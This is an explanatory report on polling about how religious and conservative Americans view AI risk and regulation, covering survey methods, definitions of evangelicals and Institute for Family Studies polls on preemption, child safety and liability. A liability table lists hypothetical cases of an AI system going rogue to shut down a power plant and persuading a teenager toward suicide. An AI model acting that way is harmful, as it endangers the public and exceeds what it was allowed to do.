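# What religious and conservative Americans think about AI risk: the survey evidence

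## The groups, the questions and how polls measure them

Americans have grown warier of artificial intelligence (AI) as it has spread. In 2021, 37% of adults felt more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. By June 2025, half did, according to *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center. Republicans (50%) and Democrats (51%) were about equally likely to feel this way. Pollsters have also asked whether government should regulate AI and whether companies should build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

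Conservative voters' answers became politically interesting because Republican leaders were promoting AI while many of these voters wanted it regulated. President Donald Trump signed executive orders under his AI Action Plan in July 2025, and that December Fortune (2025) described him as entering the election year determined to promote the technology just as voters began to doubt it. In May 2026, the poll behind Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) found that only 13% of his 2024 voters wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide. About three in four chose one of two quite different options, strict regulation or broad principles for companies to follow. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a web poll from September, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, while 42% thought Trump put innovation first.

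Groups that want limits on AI see possible allies among religious and conservative Americans. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, commissioned a May 2026 poll of only Republican voters. Churchgoers attract similar interest. Most evangelicals are Republicans, but evangelicals also have pastors and Catholics have the pope, and these leaders do not get their authority from the party.

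### Concern, regulation, prohibition and voting

Polls on AI measure general concern, support for regulation, support for prohibition, and willingness to vote on the issue. Headlines often conflate these four measures.

Concern is the least precise of these, because polls ask about different things. Pew's question is about daily life. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% gave that answer in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The Pew figure is not a count of people who fear catastrophe. When Kennedy and colleagues asked those who rated AI's risks as high to explain why, 27% mentioned the erosion of human abilities and relationships,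 and 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI.

Fear does not fully explain support for regulation. In the Quinnipiac poll 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies, so at least 13% of respondents wanted standards without being concerned about human survival. Support also depends on what people are asked to agree to. It is easier to agree that standards are a good idea than to say that government has done too little so far, which means criticising the people in office. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% of adults and 53% of Republicans said government had done too little.

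Prohibition means making some kind of AI illegal to build. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligence, but people can oppose this without wanting a law against it. The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about a legal ban in a June 2026 poll, tabulated in *AI Crosstabs* (2026). The ban would temporarily outlaw any system more powerful than existing ones, including systems well short of superintelligence. Support was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety measures.

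Willingness to vote on AI is the hardest to measure, and many questions that seem to measure it do not. The AI Policy Institute asked people to predict whether AI would become a more important political issue, which doesn't show whether it would affect their own vote. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reported that 81% of voters think it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection, but voters can want plans on many other issues too. Fox News came closer by asking how urgent federal action on AI regulation is. According to Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent and another 37% very urgent. To measure AI's salience, or how much it matters to voters relative to other issues,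 a poll has to ask them to compare it with issues such as prices, immigration or abortion.

People's answers to one of these questions predict their answers to the others less well than campaigners on either side assume. In a Politico poll in September 2026, 63% of Americans said there is a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same respondents split on whether the country should slow down to reduce that risk if it might then fall behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise staying ahead of China (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

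### Who counts as an evangelical, a practising Christian or a Catholic

Evangelicals are, loosely, Protestants who stress the authority of the Bible, personal conversion and spreading the faith. Researchers identify them by what they call themselves, their denomination or their beliefs, as Smietana explained in an article for Lifeway Research, which surveys churchgoers.

Polls usually identify evangelicals by self-description because it takes only one question: "Would you describe yourself as 'born-again' or evangelical?" Gallup has used this question since 1986, but concedes in *The Thorny Challenge of Defining Evangelicals* that it is double-barrelled, since it asks about two identities and allows only one answer. Many people who say yes would call themselves "born again" but not "evangelical", yet news reports call the whole group evangelical.

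The belief method identifies evangelicals by what they believe instead of the label they choose. Lifeway Research (2015) set out four statements that the board of the National Association of Evangelicals adopted in October of that year: that the Bible is the highest authority for what the respondent believes; that it is very important to the respondent personally to encourage non-Christians to trust Jesus Christ as their saviour; that his death on the cross is the only sacrifice that could remove the penalty of the respondent's sin; and that only people who trust in him alone receive eternal salvation. Only respondents who "strongly agree" with all four qualify. In Lifeway Research's *2025 State of American Theology Study* (2025), between 53% and 63% of adults agreed with each statement, but only 30% to 41% strongly agreed, so at most 30% could qualify. Barna Group, another Christian research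 firm, has used nine conditions instead of four, and Christianity Today (2017) compared its count with Lifeway's. A 2005 Gallup comparison set the usual question beside three belief questions.

| Test | Year | Share of US adults | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Born-again or evangelical", one question | 2005 | 42% | Gallup |
| Three core beliefs | 2005 | 22% | Gallup |
| "Born again", asked separately | 2023 | 27% | Gallup |
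| "Evangelical", asked separately | 2023 | 12% | Gallup |
| Self-described evangelical | 2017 | 24% | Smietana |
| Strong agreement with four beliefs | 2017 | 15% | Smietana |
| Barna's nine conditions | 2016 | 7% | Christianity Today |

The two definitions also cover different people. In the Lifeway survey that Smietana (2017) described, 45% of self-described evangelicals held the four beliefs, and 69% of those who held the beliefs used the label. The overlap is therefore 10% or 11% of adults, and little more than a third of the people who meet at least one definition meet both. People who held the beliefs were more often Black than those who used the label (23% against 14%) and more often attended church every week (73% against 61%), but nearly the same share were Republicans or leaned that way (65% against 64%). If the two definitions give different results on AI, party is unlikely to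 be the reason, and race or churchgoing is a more likely one.

Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 1,200 Protestants who attend services at least once a month, so it compares churchgoers who hold evangelical beliefs with churchgoers who don't. Those with evangelical beliefs worry more about AI's influence on Christianity, but this finding doesn't directly show how they differ from the general public.

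Barna defines a practising Christian as someone who identifies as Christian, attends church at least monthly and strongly agrees that faith is very important in their life. Barna's *Faith’s Shrinking Influence* (2025) found that 24% of adults met all three criteria. The category combines devout Catholics with evangelicals and mainline Protestants.

Pollsters normally count as Catholic anyone who gives that answer when asked for a religion. This includes both people who attend Mass every week and people who have not been for decades. Gallup suggests separating the devout from the lapsed, but few polls have enough Catholics to do so. The categories also overlap. When Gallup limited the group it classed as evangelical by belief in 2005 to Protestants and unaffiliated Christians, the share fell from 22% to 18%, so some of the people who met the evangelical criteria belonged to other traditions.

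### Republicans, Trump voters and MAGA voters

Many Americans call themselves independents but, when asked a second time, say they lean towards a party. Pollsters classify these leaners differently. AP-NORC (2026) counted 39% of adults as Republicans in May 2026, including the 9% of adults who were leaners. The AI Policy Institute counts leaners as independents, and about a third of the independents in its June sample leaned Republican. Its Republicans are therefore a more committed group than those in AP-NORC or Pew polls, and its independents include many people who reliably vote for one party.

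Trump voters are people who say they voted for him in 2024. In the June poll, only 68% of them called themselves Republicans, and 28% called themselves independents. MAGA voters are the part of his coalition that identifies with the "Make America Great Again" movement. Pollsters define this group in different ways. An April 2026 Fox News poll reported results for "Republicans who identify as MAGA", which leaves out MAGA supporters who call themselves independents. A pollster who starts from the 2024 vote would include them. The Fox News poll found 57% of its MAGA group favourable to AI, against 53% of all Republicans. Populist attitudes are the belief that a self-serving elite rules against the interests of ordinary people. Researchers measure them with survey items, and voters of any party may hold them.

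Polls also differ in the population they sample. Pew and AP-NORC survey all adults, Fox News surveys registered voters, and the AI Policy Institute surveys likely voters. Samples of all adults can include many nonvoters. In AP-NORC's May sample, 41% of adults did not vote in 2024.

### Panels and weights

Most polls on AI now draw on panels, which are standing pools of people who have agreed to answer surveys. In a probability panel, the pollster recruits by random sampling, so nearly every adult has a known chance of selection. Pew, for example, mails invitations to a random sample of home addresses. Most people decline at some stage. Kennedy and colleagues report a cumulative response rate of 3%, and AP-NORC reports 6.6%. Random recruitment therefore doesn't guarantee a representative sample, but its main advantage is that people can't volunteer for the panel.

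Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes how people volunteer for opt-in panels, often after seeing a banner advertisement or a social media post. Small payments for each survey attract what Pew's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* calls bogus respondents, who click through as fast as they can. They tend to answer "yes" to yes/no questions whatever the subject, and many claim to be young or Hispanic. In a 2023 test, the average error for those two groups was nearly twice that for the whole population. Pew did not test religion in that comparison, but "Are you born-again or evangelical?" is also a yes/no question, so an opt-in poll could well count as evangelical some people who are not.

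Pollsters correct an unbalanced sample by weighting the responses. If a group makes up 20% of adults but only 10% of respondents, each respondent from that group counts double. Weighting corrects only for the characteristics the pollster chooses. Pew weights by religious affiliation and party, among other characteristics. AP-NORC and the AI Policy Institute both weight by 2024 vote but not by religion, so if one of their samples had too many regular churchgoers among its Trump voters, the weighting would not correct for that.

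### Sponsors and wording

Much of the polling on AI policy comes from organisations that want policy action. In *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), the AI Policy Institute describes itself as a policy and research firm that educates policymakers and the public about an urgent need for action. Its numbers are still useful and are among the most detailed available, but its position is a reason to check how each question was worded before interpreting the results.

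ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026) asked Republican voters whether the government should have authority to delay an AI system's release if national security experts had determined that the system posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. Eighty-one per cent said yes. The question stipulates that experts have found a threat, but in practice people disagree about whether the threat is real and who gets to decide. Leaving out an answer option can affect results as much as adding a premise. Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group, let respondents say that the government would regulate AI too much or not enough, with "not sure" as the only other choice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center included "about the right amount", and 39% of Republicans chose it.

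Sponsors do not always tilt the wording. Several of the AI Policy Institute's June questions give an argument from supporters and another from critics before asking for a view. Results can also vary with the wording when no advocacy group is involved. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters chose a careful approach to developing AI over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Three months later, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters which was riskier, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might let a country like China take the lead. Only 43% of voters, and 48% of Republicans, said limited regulation; 33% of voters said strict regulation and 23% were not sure. Both questions mention China, but the Napolitan question attaches a drawback to strict rules,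 whereas a "careful" approach has no obvious drawback and does not commit anyone to a law.

### How large the error is for a subgroup

A poll's margin of error describes how far its result might differ by chance from the result of asking everyone. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a share *p*, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is largest when *p* is 50%. Strictly, the formula does not apply to polls of volunteers, as Narrative Strategies (2026) acknowledged of its own opt-in poll. Pollsters still publish margins for these polls, which serve as a rough minimum for the likely error.

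The AI Policy Institute's June poll had 1,007 respondents, for which the formula gives a margin of error of 3.1 points. The stated margin is larger, at 4.2 points, because of weighting. When some respondents count for much more than others, the results are less precise, as they would be with a smaller sample. Dividing 4.2 by 3.1 gives an inflation factor of about 1.36.

The poll included 339 Republicans. At 50%, the formula gives them a margin of 5.3 points, and multiplying by 1.36 brings it to about 7. (This assumes that weighting affects Republicans as much as everyone else. AP-NORC, which publishes a separate margin for its 412 Republicans, puts it at 5.9 points, an inflation of about 1.22.)

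Comparing two parties adds their errors together. In the June poll 88% of 362 Democrats and 83% of 339 Republicans agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". The margin on that gap is

1.36 × 1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12/362 + 0.83 × 0.17/339) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 points. The true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from Republicans being 2 points more favourable to Democrats being 12 points more favourable. A headline that the parties disagree would be unfounded, and so would a headline that they agree equally. To tell a 5-point gap from zero at these levels, the poll would have needed roughly twice as many people.

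Polls measure religious groups less precisely. If 15% of a similar sample held evangelical beliefs, that would be about 150 people, with a margin of error near 11 points. This may be one reason most AI polls report results by party and few report them by religion. The AI Policy Institute's tables break results down by sex, party, race, education, vote and age. The summer 2026 wave of the Annenberg survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), does so by party, age and use of AI. Pew weights its sample by religious affiliation, and Kennedy and colleagues asked whether AI should advise people about their faith in God (73% said it should play no role), but they published no results by religion. Fox News is a partial exception. It found that 52% of Catholics were favourable to AI, compared with 43% of all voters.

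Surveys built around religion have the opposite gap. Lifeway's survey asked churchgoers about sermons and AI's influence on Christianity, but not about federal rules. Barna surveyed 1,514 adults in November 2025 for a project on faith and AI with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. By Barna's figure of 24%, about 360 of them would be practising Christians. A majority among Republicans isn't necessarily a majority among evangelicals, because in Lifeway's 2017 figures a third of self-described evangelicals were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

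## The view that conservative voters want strict rules on AI

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a pro-family think tank in Virginia, makes the fullest case that conservative voters want strict rules on AI. IFS opposes preemption, in which federal law stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) argue that Republican leaders have misjudged their supporters by backing "accelerationism", the view that the United States must lead in AI and should remove whatever slows it down.

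According to Toscano and Stone, most voters expect AI to harm society, want its makers to pay for the damage and see no moral duty to speed up its development. Trump voters broadly share these views, and in IFS's polls more of them oppose preemption than support it, even though Trump wants it. This opposition is the strongest evidence, because people who simply followed their party would have supported preemption.

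The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) attributes these attitudes to families' experience of two decades of technology that brought harms as well as benefits. It says families don't want AI companies to get the kind of legal shield that social media companies have had. Toscano and Stone add the moral claim that any company that sells "intelligence" takes on the duties that go with it. On this account, strict rules are a conservative cause because they protect children and leave power with the states, and they are also popular. An opinion article listed as IFS's *Perspective* (2025) calls AI policy a possible "vehicle for unity and bipartisanship".

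### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a provision to block state regulation of AI for ten years. A week later Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that was leading a coalition against the provision, published a poll of 1,022 voters by the firm Echelon Insights. Republican voters opposed putting the provision in the bill by 50% to 31%, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025). Of all voters polled, 59% opposed it.

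The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) ran its own poll of 763 people who had voted in 2024, conducted with the pollster YouGov on 18 June. It asked whether they supported or opposed legislation that would "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years", without mentioning a budget bill, children or harms. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* reports that 55% of voters opposed the legislation, 18% supported it and 27% were not sure. Among Trump voters, 44% opposed it, 23% supported it and 33% were not sure.

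This is probably the fairest question in the IFS series, although it also left out the supporters' arguments about competition with China and the promise of federal rules later. The 21-point gap among Trump voters is too large to be due to chance. If about half the sample voted for Trump, the margin of error on that gap is roughly 8 points before accounting for weighting. But 44% is not a majority, and a third of Trump voters had no view.

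IFS wrote that Americans were unaware of the provision when the House passed it, so many respondents probably first heard of it in the survey. Comparing the two polls gives a rough idea of what the undecided would say. In the Common Sense Media poll, 19% of Republicans took neither side, compared with 33% of Trump voters in the IFS poll. Opposition was 6 points higher in the Common Sense Media poll, and support was 8 points higher. The comparison is rough because Republicans and Trump voters are not the same group and the questions differed. Still, it gives no reason to think that the undecided privately oppose preemption, and they may split about evenly if pressed.

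Strong opinions were more lopsided. Among all voters in June, 36% were strongly opposed and only 7% strongly in favour. Opposition was highest, at 67%, among people with family incomes of $120,000 or more, while poorer voters were more often unsure. This does not fit well with the idea of a working-class revolt against a technology elite.

### Child safety

In September 2025 the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* reported much larger numbers. YouGov asked 2,000 voting-age Americans four questions. On the first three, respondents agreed or disagreed with a rule, and on the fourth they had to choose between two priorities for Congress.

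| Proposal | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors | 96% | 93% |
| Let families sue if an AI product contributed to harm to their child | 88% | 95% |
| Give AI companies a legal duty to act in users' best interests | 92% | 93% |
| Put guardrails for children ahead of blocking state AI laws | 89% | 95% |

Near-unanimity of this kind is rare in American polling, though there is little reason to doubt it on sexual chatbots. The question format contributed to it. The three agree-or-disagree questions offered four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with no middle option. On each question, at most four of the 2,000 respondents gave no opinion, whereas over a quarter of voters had been unsure in June. The 90% in September could therefore include people with only a faint leaning, who could have answered "not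 sure" in June.

The fourth question has a bigger problem. It asked respondents to choose between preventing state laws that "could burden tech companies and slow industry growth" and protecting children from "addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide". Few people would rank industry growth above a child's life, whatever they think about the division of power between Washington and the states. Congress could also do both, as the White House later recommended. Its national framework covers child protection as well as preemption of certain state laws, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. The 89% therefore measures the priority that Trump voters give to children, not their opposition to preemption. Toscano and Stone nevertheless later listed this poll among three that found "overwhelming bipartisan opposition to the measure".

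The Common Sense Media poll gives an estimate of how much a reason such as protecting children adds to opposition, because it put several versions of the issue to the same Republicans. When the question only described the moratorium, half opposed it, and opponents led supporters by 19 points. When a statement said that Congress should not stop state rules because doing so could roll back protections for children, 68% agreed. And 78% agreed with a statement that states shouldn't have to "sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Giving a reason therefore added roughly 18 to 28 points.

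In a later IFS question, Toscano and Stone asked registered voters about AI companions for children in general, without mentioning sex. Sixty-three percent were opposed, including 23% who would allow exceptions. That is a clear majority, but far short of the earlier 9 to 1. Another 30% thought companions were all right if they did not replace human friends. Parents who want sexual chatbots banned may have no settled view on how governments should treat the most powerful AI systems.

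### The defence bill and the rival poll

The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1 in the summer. In November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, showed interest in adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Institute for Family Studies used YouGov again, with a sample of 1,000, to ask whether voters supported or opposed using "a military spending bill" to stop states from regulating AI. *Poll: Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reports that 57% of voters were against and 19% were for.

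Those figures are for all voters. Harris voters were against, 70% to 14%, and so were Trump voters, 43% to 25%. The article's opening summary refers to majorities "across parties", but its figures show only a plurality of Trump voters against.

Naming a military spending bill in the question could have distorted the answers. Some people dislike it when Congress slips unrelated measures into large bills, and a conservative might worry about anything that could delay military funding. The answers can be checked against the earlier polls.

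| Poll | Group | What Congress would do | Against | For | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Republicans | Put a ten-year block in the budget bill | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| IFS, June 2025 | Trump voters | Block state rules for ten years | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| IFS, November 2025 | Trump voters | Add a block to a military spending bill | 43% | 25% | 32% |

The June and November results are almost identical, so the military bill probably did not drive opposition. However, IFS also dropped the words "for ten years", and the two changes could have cancelled out. A better test would give each wording to a random half of the same sample. Still, opposition was steady across three polls by two pollsters, at between 62% and 66% of those who took a side.

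Based on the November figures, opponents of preemption would need to win over a little more than a fifth of undecided Trump voters to reach half of Trump voters, while supporters would need more than three-quarters. Trump's backing might persuade that many, but it had not done so by November, even though the White House already supported the measure.

The Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) announced the result on 21 November. The next day TechNet (2025), a lobby group for technology companies, began polling 1,978 registered voters and got a seemingly opposite result. TechNet reported that 75% wanted a single national AI policy and 68% agreed that state and local authorities should not set security standards for AI. In another TechNet poll, 76% preferred a single national policy "after hearing about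 options", and 69% agreed that a patchwork of state laws would entrench big developers at the expense of start-ups.

In IFS's next survey, in December, 62% of voters said that states should be free to make rules on how businesses and households use AI. If both this figure and the 68% are right, at least 30% of voters hold both views. A voter could consistently hold both, since security standards are only one kind of rule. But the sponsors on each side wrote a statement that suited them, and a likelier explanation is that many people agree with whichever reasonable-sounding statement a pollster puts to them.

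The two sets of answers are also compatible because voters may want a national law and still want states to be free to act. In the Common Sense Media poll, 73% wanted both levels of government to regulate AI. In the May 2026 Fox News poll, Balara reported that 51% of voters gave the federal government a great deal of responsibility for AI, against 39% for state governments. When Politico asked who should set the rules, 59% of Trump voters named the federal government. Attachment to states' rights therefore does not explain much of the opposition to preemption. A more likely explanation is that IFS described a ban on state rules with nothing to replace them, and people did not want AI left without rules.

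That was an accurate description of the 2025 moratorium, but it fits later proposals less well. Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed officials to prepare a uniform federal framework that would override conflicting state laws, so the proposal was now to replace state rules with federal ones. This has not happened yet. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the White House had given no sign of taking a state to court under the order, and that leading members of both parties had criticised a House draft.

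### Threat, blame and liability

IFS conducted its largest survey in December 2025, and Toscano and Stone published it in January 2026. The almost 6,200 respondents came from a national sample and larger samples in six states. Toscano and Stone class five of these as Republican states (Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah) and Michigan as a swing state. They used a different polling company from the one behind the September poll, but do not name the new company.

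The headline figure from IFS is that 71% of voters take a negative view of how AI will affect society. Respondents picked one of four descriptions: "a big threat" (36%), "concerning" (35%), "intriguing" (21%) or "exciting" (8%). There was no mixed or neutral option, and "concerning" is a mild word that even an enthusiast might choose. A few weeks later, the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey found that 42% of adults expected AI's effects on the country to be negative and 17% expected them to be positive, while about four in ten gave neither answer. The ratio of negative to positive is about 2.5 to 1 in both surveys, so IFS has the direction right, but its four-way choice counted many ambivalent people as pessimists or optimists. People are also more positive about AI's effect on their own lives, with 55% optimistic in the November TechNet poll.

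Toscano and Stone have only weak evidence for their claim that concern is "growing rapidly". They compare the 71% with 55% in their 2024 survey, which covered only young adults, and they warn in a footnote against making too much of the comparison.

The questions on liability are better evidence because they are about what government should do. About 80% of respondents wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harms to children. Toscano and Stone then described five cases and asked whether the company should face "major financial fines or penalties".

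| What the AI system did | Share of voters who would penalise the company |
|---|---|
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43% |

The 27-point drop from the first case to the last shows that respondents were reading the questions. People who agreed to every proposal, or who wanted to punish AI companies for anything, would have given similar answers throughout. Support for penalties differed by only about one point between the power plant case and the suicide case, so it is not confined to cases involving children. This is some of the best evidence in the series that concern extends to catastrophic harm.

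Toscano and Stone report strong support for AI regulation among "Republican-aligned" voters, a group that combines Trump voters with conservatives who did not vote. They also report that support for liability tended to be higher in the Republican states than in the country as a whole. But the differences were a few points in either direction, and a state sample of about 500, as in Utah, has a margin of error of more than 4 points. The state samples also include Democrats. More direct evidence comes from the *Utah Poll* (2026) by the Institute for Family Studies (IFS), in which 63% of Utah Republicans and 68% of Utah Democrats supported states' right to regulate AI. IFS also cites a Public Opinion Strategies survey in which 90% of respondents backed a Utah bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI publish their plans for preventing harm to children and the public.

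Strict rules can take the form of liability, which makes companies pay through courts or fines after something has gone wrong. A voter can favour liability while distrusting a regulator that approves products in advance, so support for it does not by itself show support for licences, limits on computing power or a halt to superintelligence.

### Five quotations without names

Toscano and Stone also showed respondents five statements by public figures, in random order and with the names removed. The two critical or cautious statements came from Pope Leo XIV and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri. The three favourable ones came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI. *As AI 'Nudify' Apps Proliferate, Polls Show Strong Majority of U.S. Voters* (2026),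 published in The Washington Stand by the Christian conservative Family Research Council, reports the share of neutral responses to three of the statements.

| Speaker | Gist of the statement | Agree | Disagree | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo XIV | AI builders should cultivate moral discernment and respect life | 60% | 8% | 32% |
| Hawley | AI is working against the working man and for a rich elite | 44% | 18% | 38% |
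| Altman | AI will bring enormous gains through faster science | 38% | 18% | 44% |
| Sacks | Help American companies win by removing red tape | 35% | 21% | 44% |
| Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% | 31% | 37% |

(The neutral figures for Altman and Sacks are what remains after the other two.)

The pope's statement came first by a wide margin, with 60% agreeing. In it, he says that people who build AI should do so conscientiously and that their systems should reflect justice, solidarity and reverence for life. He mentions no law, regulator or penalty. A libertarian who wanted no AI rules could agree with it, as could most AI executives, so it is surprising that 40% did not. The 60% is close to worthless as evidence about regulation, but it does show that moral language about AI puts few people off.

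It also does not show that voters listen to the pope, since they did not know who was speaking. IFS still called him "by far the most popular spokesman among Utah voters".

Hawley's statement is a harder test because in it he accuses AI of installing "a rich and powerful elite" and undermining America. More than twice as many people agreed as disagreed, which is a strong result for a populist attack on an entire technology. Still, those who agreed were not a majority, and this statement also contains no policy.

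Sacks's statement is the only one of the five that takes a position on regulation, which it opposes. More voters agreed with it than disagreed. Toscano and Stone correctly point out that it was less popular than the statements by Leo and Hawley, but plurality support for cutting red tape still counts somewhat against the claim that voters want strict rules. The statement also appeals to national success, so some of those who agreed may have been endorsing American companies more than deregulation. In Utah the result was almost even, at 30% to 29%. Andreessen's statement was much less popular there, with 23% agreeing and disagreement 17 points higher. If Utah is typical of Republican states, conservatives are unenthusiastic about grand claims for AI and divided about red tape.

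### Whether the survey was neutral

IFS had campaigned against preemption before it ran these polls, and Toscano and Stone expect some readers to suspect that they wrote the questions to get the answers they wanted. They say they worded every question as neutrally as possible, and they cite as evidence that several respondents used the comment box to accuse the survey of favouring the AI industry. Dozens of comments were negative about AI and very few were positive.

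This is a weak defence, because the comments show at most that a small group detests AI. The dozens of comments came from perhaps 1% of the roughly 6,200 respondents, and people who bother to write are likely to be the angriest. Someone who thinks AI "is the ruination of the entire world", as one respondent did, will find a balanced question too favourable to AI. Toscano and Stone also did not code the comments systematically, so there is no count to check.

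Two results give better reasons to trust the survey, because a sponsor willing to slant its questions would have tried to avoid them. Nearly half of voters (47%) were not at all worried about losing their job to AI within two years. And in an experiment that Toscano and Stone ran with hypothetical candidates, Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about those who backed preemption.

Other polls also suggest that conservative voters want more regulation of AI. In Annenberg's poll, 53% of Republicans said government had done too little on AI, a far smaller majority than the 88% to 96% that IFS found for its child-safety rules. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported similar support in two states that Trump carried in 2024, though its figures combine voters of all parties.

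Hayden, Toscano and Burchfiel (2026) go further in *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1*, writing that after eight surveys IFS has "yet to find voter opposition" to a policy that would give lawmakers more latitude over AI. Their latest example is a July 2026 YouGov survey of 2,000 parents of school-age children, in which 75% supported pausing the introduction of AI into schools and 25% opposed it. Republicans supported a pause by 3 to 1. The two figures add up to 100%, so again nobody was counted as unsure. The eight surveys are weaker evidence than they sound, because IFS chose all the policies. Of the IFS policy questions described here, only the forced choice of September 2025 mentioned drawbacks of regulation, namely burdens on tech companies and slower industry growth, and it set them against harm to children.

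### When the White House proposed safety tests

In spring 2026 the Trump administration began to consider testing advanced AI models before their release, an idea it had earlier opposed. The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) and YouGov polled 1,000 Americans about the proposal on 7 May. In *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*, IFS reports that 82% of voters supported it and 4% opposed it, while Trump voters supported it by 90% to 3%. ARI found that same week that about three in four Republican voters favoured a similar plan.

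Together with the preemption polls, this is the strongest support for Toscano's view. Trump voters leaned against the president when he wanted to stop states from making rules, but almost all of them backed him when he considered making some himself. Testing before release is also stricter than liability, because a model that fails might never reach the public. The Institute for Family Studies' *AMERICANS BACK AI PROTECTIONS* (2026) quotes Daniel Cochrane of IFS saying on *War Room*, the programme hosted by Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, that 82% of Americans support "mandatory safeguards". His claim is broader than the poll question, which covered one proposal for vetting models, because "safeguards" could include many other measures.

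It is harder to tell whether Trump voters supported testing itself or were following Trump. IFS also asked, without mentioning the White House, whether AI systems should be evaluated for national security and for the well-being of children and families. Support was 88% and 87%, with Trump and Harris voters about equal. Leaving out the White House seems to have raised support among Harris voters, who had been at 79%, and made little difference among Trump voters. That would suggest that Trump voters' support doesn't depend on his name. But the White House's change of position had already been reported in April, and IFS has no poll on testing from the months when the administration opposed it.

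## The view that Trump's core voters favour rapid AI development

Supporters of rapid AI development say the United States must win an AI race against China. They argue that a rival that dominated AI would be more dangerous than American companies with few rules, and that separate laws in fifty states would slow those companies down. On this view, Trump's voters want to win the race, trust him to manage the technology and are more optimistic about it than Democrats. Trump himself wrote in September 2026 that AI needed only a "strong and smart" president as a guardrail, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*.

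### The industry's evidence

The richest political group on this side is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Technology executives and investors back it because they want faster development and lighter regulation. By June 2026 it had raised over $100 million and entered nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Zac Moffatt, one of the group's strategists, told Fox News that "recent success across other primaries" had allowed it to support more "pro-innovation candidates".

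Primary wins are weak evidence about Trump's core voters. Leading the Future supports candidates in both parties, and Trump had endorsed two of the Republicans in its next round of races. His endorsement or the group's money might explain a win as well as the candidates' views on AI would. The group held roughly $31 million in mid-July, about a hundred times as much as Defending Our Values, a Republican-focused pro-safety committee, according to figures in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

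In a November 2025 poll, TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, asked registered voters which of two AI policies they would prefer "even if neither is exactly right". Seventy-one per cent chose a single national development policy, and 29% chose "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". The poll didn't let respondents answer "both" or "not sure", and the word "mandating" makes the states sound heavy-handed.

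Even so, the wording probably did not distort the result much. When Politico asked Trump voters in spring 2026 who should set the rules, 59% named the federal government and 24% the states. Among those who named one or the other, the federal share was also 71%. TechNet seems to be right that most voters, including Trump's, prefer one set of rules. But neither option in its question specified how strict the rules would be, so even someone who wanted the federal government to license every powerful model would have chosen the national policy.

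TechNet's next question is less fair. TechNet told respondents that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills that year, then asked how concerned they were that "this fragmented system of AI laws" would make it harder to beat adversaries like China. Most bills never become laws, so the number of bills does not show that such a system exists. TechNet also gave no reason why a state might want its own law.

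### How much voters care about beating China

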